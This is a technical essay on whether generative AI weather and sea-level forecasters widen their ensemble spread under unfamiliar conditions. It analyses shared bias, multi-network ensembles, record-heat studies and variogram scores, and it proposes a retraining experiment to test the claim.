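These checks alone cannot show that a model will predict high uncertainty when its forecasts are wrong, because nearly all the cases they use resemble the model's training data. A user most needs a warning when conditions are new and the forecasts go wrong in a way that training never corrected. A few studies have tested generative forecasters under changed conditions, with mixed results.

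### What the strong claim requires

For a given set of inputs, let the possible outcomes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let a large ensemble have mean m and spread s. Then

expected squared error = σ² + (m − μ)²

The first term is the unpredictability that remains once the inputs are known. The second comes from the gap between m and μ, which is the model's own error and would recur if the same inputs came up again. Under the strong claim, s² tracks the whole sum, so the spread grows when m is far from μ, even for inputs unlike any in the training data. This doesn't require a forecaster to predict the chance error on a single day.

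Sampling one trained network with fresh noise doesn't measure that gap. If the learned distribution is centred in the wrong place, the samples will be too. This shared bias increases the error without increasing the spread.

Training on a loss such as the CRPS can build a network's typical mistakes into its spread, but only mistakes that occurred during training.

Suppose the ideal forecaster from the town example is used in a summer unlike any it was trained on. It still distinguishes settled from unsettled days, but every ensemble member is now 2 degrees too cool.

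| | Settled days | Unsettled days |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1 | 3 |
| Root-mean-square error without the bias | 1 | 3 |
| Root-mean-square error with the bias | √(1 + 4) = 2.24 | √(9 + 4) = 3.61 |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval, with the bias | 36% | 83% |

The spread–error ratio falls from 1 to 0.75, so it would reveal the problem if the test included that summer. The correlation between spread and absolute error falls from 0.51 to 0.26 but stays positive. The spread-reliability slope stays at 1 because the variance and the expected squared error both rise by 8 from settled to unsettled days.

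Drawing more members would not help, because they would all share the same bias. Google DeepMind (2026) has enlarged its cyclone ensemble from the 50 members it used in 2025, which should describe unlikely storm tracks better but cannot remove a shared bias. If the bias had been present in earlier summers, the town could have measured and subtracted it, so the strong claim matters for biases that nobody has had a chance to measure.

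### Is uncertainty far from sensors "epistemic"?

Wide spread in a model's forecasts for a gap between sensors can look like uncertainty about the model itself. More sensors would reduce this spread, and many researchers use "epistemic" for any uncertainty that more information would reduce.

The label is misleading here, as kriging shows. Even when the covariances are known exactly, leaving no doubt about the model, the uncertainty still grows with distance from the observations. A second sensor would reduce that uncertainty, but more training data would not.

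More sensors would reduce uncertainty about the present state of the air or water, while more training data or a better network would reduce uncertainty about the model. A generative forecaster can represent the first kind of uncertainty correctly and still leave out the second.

The usual definitions blur this difference. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. But they also treat part of their forecast uncertainty as approximately aleatoric and recommend new or better-placed observations to reduce it. They mostly avoid the problem by naming each part of the uncertainty after the model component that produces it.

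*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) instead calls the spread among ensemble members aleatoric uncertainty if they differ through a random input, and epistemic uncertainty if they come from different models. By that convention, the spread of SOLID's samples is aleatoric everywhere, including far from the sensors, because the samples differ only in their noise.

### Training several networks

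FGN, the weather model that Alet and colleagues built in 2025, uses both sources of variation. Each of its four networks starts training from different random weights and produces 14 of the 56 ensemble members, with new noise at every time step. Each member uses the same network throughout its fifteen-day forecast. Where the four networks' forecasts differ, the pooled ensemble becomes wider.

How much this helps depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. For a given set of inputs, let each network's bias be a shared part c plus an individual part that varies between networks with variance τ². With J networks and many members from each, the averages over repeated training are

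pooled variance = σ² + (1 − 1/J)τ²

expected squared error = σ² + c² + τ²/J

The shared part of the bias increases the error but not the spread. If σ is 1 and all four networks are 2 degrees too cool, the spread stays at 1 while the error is 2.24, just as with one network. If there is no shared bias and the individual biases have a standard deviation of 2, the pooled ensemble is too wide. Its spread is 2, but its error is only 1.41 because averaging the networks cancels part of their biases. With four networks, the spread and error match only if the squared shared bias, c², is half the variance of the individual biases, τ².

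Networks with the same design and training data are likely to share many faults, including any errors in the data.

FGN's spread–error ratio was close to 1 at all lead times, but this result is for the whole system. Alet and colleagues also tested a smaller version with one network, whose average CRPS was 2.7% better than GenCast's, or 4% better after training on forecasts of several steps. The full system was 6.5% better than GenCast, but it has more and larger networks and a shorter time step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra spread.

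Adding networks can also introduce faults. During validation, one of FGN's networks produced some unstable forecasts. Alet and colleagues noticed the problem by checking how much the forecasts varied at each spatial scale, and trained a replacement.

*U-Cast* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, between a four-network ensemble and a single network. The ensemble had a better CRPS for nearly all variables and lead times, by up to 4% for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level one to five days ahead. The improvement could come from a more accurate mean, a better spread or both. The four networks also share a first stage of training and differ only in a short second stage, so errors learned in the first stage can persist in all of them.

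Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the sources of spread separately in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*. Their model, Pangu-Bayes, combines eight random versions of the network's weights with six perturbed versions of the atmosphere. They used 88 tropical cyclones from 2023 to compare an ensemble that varied only the atmosphere with one that varied only the weights. The atmosphere ensemble predicted the track better in at least one forecast for 78% of the cyclones, and the weights ensemble predicted the intensity better in at least one forecast for 66%.

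Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. If the two ensembles were equally good and there were just two independent forecasts per cyclone, each ensemble would beat the other at least once for 75% of the cyclones.

Hu and colleagues also examined forecasts where both patterns occurred together. The weights ensemble was generally wider, yet the atmosphere ensemble had a 26% lower CRPS for the track. Choosing forecasts that already showed the pattern exaggerates the difference, but the result still shows that extra spread from varying a network's weights need not be useful. The strong claim also depends on several sources of error that Hu and colleagues say their model uncertainty leaves out, including the choice of architecture and conditions that differ from the training data.

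### Changing the sensors or the region

Almeida and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses data from an instrument. They used Aardvark Weather, which forecasts directly from raw observations. They added random noise in its encoder, which turns observations into a map of the atmosphere, and dropout in the part that moves this map forward in time. For each of seven noise draws they made seven dropout draws, which gave 49 ensemble members. Comparing the members shows how much of the variance comes from each source.

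They then withheld the data from IASI, a satellite instrument that was the model's most influential source of observations. The variance from the encoder rose by 66 to 84% in forecasts for one to four days ahead, as it should when observations are missing. But the encoder supplies only 13% of the total variance at day 1, so even an 80% rise would add only about 10% to the total. The variance from dropout fell slightly, which offset much of this increase. Overall, the total variance changed by between −3% and +4%, so a user who saw only the total spread would hardly have noticed that the instrument was missing.

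This was a failure if the errors grew noticeably without IASI, because the total spread should then have grown too.

The experiment also shows that part of the spread can be labeled as model uncertainty without measuring it. The dropout rate is fixed at 5%, so, as Almeida and colleagues point out, it can't respond to the amount of training data. They also found that some of the variance from dropout makes up for uncertainty about the observations. When they trained the forecasting part without the encoder's noise, the encoder's share of the day-1 variance rose from 14% to 25%.

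Donner and colleagues instead tested OAT in a new region, leaving Switzerland and its surroundings out of its training. When OAT was given readings from most of the local stations, its CRPS there was 36% lower for temperature and 28% lower for rain than that of a version without station readings, so its forecasts were still useful.

There is less evidence about the spread in unfamiliar regions, because Donner and colleagues show calibration histograms only for versions of OAT that they trained and tested in the same region. The Swiss temperature forecasts whose spread was too wide came from one of these versions, trained on other Swiss stations, so they are not evidence about unfamiliar regions.

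The ratio of absolute error to CRPS gives an indirect clue. It is 1.41 for calibrated normal forecasts, but would be 1.31 if every spread were half the correct size and 1.22 if every spread were double. OAT's ratio for temperature was 1.38 in the excluded region and 1.39 in the ordinary European test. If the errors were roughly normal, the spread was about as good in the excluded region as in familiar ones. Local readings probably helped by correcting much of any bias in OAT's forecasts there.

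OAT's predicted uncertainty also became much wider during the extreme rain that flooded Switzerland's Maggia valley on 29 and 30 June 2024. Its average error for accumulated rain at test stations was 5.5 mm, against 14.1 mm for COSMO, the physical model that supplied its input. Donner and colleagues describe the wider uncertainty as desirable, which it was for users.

But OAT's forecasts could have widened just because it predicted more rain, not because the conditions were unfamiliar. It describes the amount of rain in wet hours with a log-normal distribution. If the shape of that distribution stays the same, its standard deviation is proportional to its mean, so predicting five times as much rain makes the spread five times as wide. A single flood can't show that OAT responded to unfamiliar conditions, which would require both its spread and its errors to be larger than in other forecasts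 of similar amounts.

### Record-breaking weather

Record heat seems a natural test because it exceeds anything in the local history. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined temperature forecasts over land for 2022, made up to five days ahead. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. The AI models were WeatherNext 2, which is based on FGN, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast.

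Between 39% and 45% of the records were higher than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. The difference was smaller at weather stations, where 62% to 63% of records were higher than every physical member and 50% to 52% were higher than every AI member.

Even the AI models' lower figures look like overconfidence, since the outcome should be above all 64 members of a perfect ensemble only once in 65 forecasts. But selecting records means selecting unusually high outcomes. If a perfect forecast is normal and the old record is z spreads above its centre, the share of new records above every member is

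[1 − Φ(z)⁶⁵] / [65 · (1 − Φ(z))]

This is 3% when the old record equals the forecast mean, 10% when it is one spread above the mean, and 52% when it is two spreads above. So a perfect forecaster could also miss 9 to 21% of records in this way.

Comparing the predicted number of records with the number that occurred avoids the problem, because it uses every forecast. Three days ahead, both AI models predicted about 3–6% more records than occurred, while the physical ensemble predicted about a third too few. A standard statistical correction of the physical ensemble reduced the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% too many records.

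Members of the physical ensemble can also agree and still be wrong. For the heatwave of 19 July 2022, the ensemble's forecasts for London narrowed as the day approached, but the actual temperature was higher than all 50 members predicted at 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave that temperature substantial probability at those lead times.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, using records from 1979 to 2021. They measured the CRPS only over values beyond the old record, but included days without a new record so that false alarms counted too. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold. For wind, three of them scored 16 to 19% better, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse.

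The probabilities were less reliable. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked separately at temperatures that beat the old heat record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. Two days ahead, two AI ensembles predicted such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two predicted it about two-thirds as often as it occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted it eight times as often as it occurred. These ratios are uncertain because the event happened in only 28 combinations of place and time. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted more than five times as many wind records of similar size as occurred.

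Nearly all of WeatherNext 2's advantage for heat records came from days when no record was set, because it assigned records a lower probability on those days than ECMWF's ensemble did. On days when a record was set, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and 18% worse for the largest records. This doesn't prove that ECMWF's ensemble was better, because looking only at those days favours a forecaster that predicts too many records. For extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 did much better on the events themselves. Its score beyond the record was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for ECMWF's ensemble.

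The results also depend heavily on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in ECMWF's operational analyses and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 were records in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage when ERA5 was the reference.

These studies are good evidence that AI ensembles can predict local records, but only indirect evidence about the strong claim, because a local record may still fall within a model's training data. A temperature that would be unprecedented in London is ordinary in Seville, and a global model is trained on data from both. Wessel and colleagues accept that the models may still have limits when they extrapolate.

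### Sea level at eight tide gauges

A forecaster can also make errors that no check at a single location would reveal. Suppose the sea levels at two harbours always rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A forecaster that gives the right distribution for each harbour but treats them as independent has a perfect CRPS, spread–error ratio and coverage at both. But its spread for the average of the two is 7.1 cm instead of 10 cm.

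Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, looked for this kind of fault. Their diffusion model predicts weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. The sea levels came from an ocean reanalysis, not the gauges' own readings. They trained the model on data from 1993–2018 and tested it with 500 ensemble members for each of 184 starting weeks in 2022–2025. For comparison, they drew 500 values from the same week of the year in the training period.

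The diffusion model had a better CRPS than these past values at every gauge and lead time. To test the relations between gauges, Howard and Barnes used the variogram score. For each pair of gauges, with observed levels y₁ and y₂ and predicted levels x₁ and x₂, the penalty is

(√|y₁ − y₂| − average over members of √|x₁ − x₂|)²

On this score, the diffusion model did worse than the past values at every lead time. Shuffling its members separately at each gauge made the score even worse, so the model had learned something about how the gauges vary together. The energy score, which also assesses all eight gauges together, mostly did not reveal the problem. On that score, the diffusion model did better than the past values at shorter lead times, and there was no significant difference at 8 and 12 weeks.

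The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels had a correlation of 0.98 in the training data. Howard and Barnes think the model may have correlated these two gauges too strongly. Too little correlation could have the same effect, because the real differences between the gauges are so small that a little independent noise would make the predicted differences much too large.

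Rising sea level may explain part of the good CRPS. The past values come from 1993–2018, when the sea was lower than in the test years, and Howard and Barnes describe removing the average and the seasonal cycle from the data, but not a trend. The diffusion model receives the current sea level. A rise shared by all the gauges would therefore improve the model's CRPS relative to the past values, but would cancel out in the differences between gauges.

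Howard and Barnes tested whether more data would help by training diffusion models on the simple chaotic system Lorenz-96, using the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of weather. Five days ahead, both scores improved with more data, but the skill (the improvement over past values) was always smaller on the variogram score than on the CRPS. Ten days ahead, the CRPS skill kept growing with more data while the variogram skill stayed near zero. A simple linear regression showed the same pattern. Howard and Barnes conclude that the learned distributions have a structural fault that more data can't be assumed to fix.

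But a perfect forecaster would also show a gap. The variogram score uses the size of the difference between two places and ignores its sign, which makes modest skill hard to see. Suppose everything is normally distributed, and a perfect forecast explains a share r² of the variance, both at single places and in the differences between them. Then

CRPS skill = 1 − √(1 − r²)

variogram skill ≈ 0.69r⁴ + 0.13r⁸ + 0.05r¹² + …

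| Share of variance explained | CRPS skill | Variogram skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | 29% | 18% |
| 90% | 68% | 70% |

The gap in Lorenz-96 is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and so is the fact that it persists with more data. Howard and Barnes also found that, five days ahead, the ratio of the two skills was 0.75 for the diffusion model and 0.91 for an ensemble that used the system's true equations and had a similar spread. This suggests that learned models do worse, but the ratio also falls when forecasts are less accurate.

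The tide-gauge result is stronger because the variogram score is proper. A perfect forecaster can't have a worse expected score than past values, so the diffusion model must have had a fault. Its network is small, and larger models may do better. For instance, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for averages over areas of various sizes, which depend on how neighbouring places vary together.

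### An experiment for the strong claim

A direct test would change the conditions on purpose and compare spread with error on both sides of the change:

1. Define the new conditions by the model's inputs, before looking at the outcomes. Choosing cases by their outcomes, as with records, can make even a perfect forecaster look overconfident.
2. Train two copies of the model, one with examples of the new conditions and one without.
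3. Test both copies on the same new cases and the same familiar ones, recording the spread, the error of the ensemble mean and the coverage of the intervals.
4. Discard the forecasts with the widest spread and measure the error of the rest, first within each set of conditions and then with the two sets mixed.

The test needs both copies because new conditions may also be harder to predict. If the copies differ only in whether they saw such conditions in training, the copy trained without them makes additional error because the conditions are unfamiliar, and its spread should be correspondingly larger. Wessel and colleagues also suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining, to see how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar past events.

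A test that discards forecasts within the new conditions can give a misleading pass. Suppose half the cases come from familiar summers and half from the summer when every member is 2 degrees too cool. The table compares the original spread, which ignores the bias, with a spread that includes it.

| | Spread ignores the bias | Spread includes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in the new summer, settled / unsettled | 1 / 3 | 2.24 / 3.61 |
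| Error in the new summer, all forecasts | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Error in the new summer, narrower half | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Spread–error ratio of that half | 0.45 | 1 |
| Error of the narrowest quarter, both summers mixed | 1.73 | 1.00 |

In both columns, discarding the wider half of the forecasts lowers the error in the new summer from 3.00 to 2.24, because it removes the unsettled days. The columns differ in the spread–error ratio and the mixed test. The narrowest quarter of all forecasts contains only settled days from familiar summers when the spread includes the bias, but half of it comes from the summer with the bias when the spread leaves the bias out.

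SOLID's simulated fluid would suit this experiment because researchers could change the force that stirs the fluid and still know the true value everywhere. With 200 independent cases in each set of conditions, the spread–error ratio would have a standard error of roughly 5%. A weather version is also feasible, since training all four of U-Cast's networks took the equivalent of 11.8 days on one H200 chip, compared with 490 chip-days for each of FGN's four networks.

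The test would need several kinds of change, because a model could respond correctly to a stronger force but not to a faulty sensor. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high can still give values well within the training range. Unless a neighbouring sensor contradicts it, nothing in the inputs could widen the forecast's spread.
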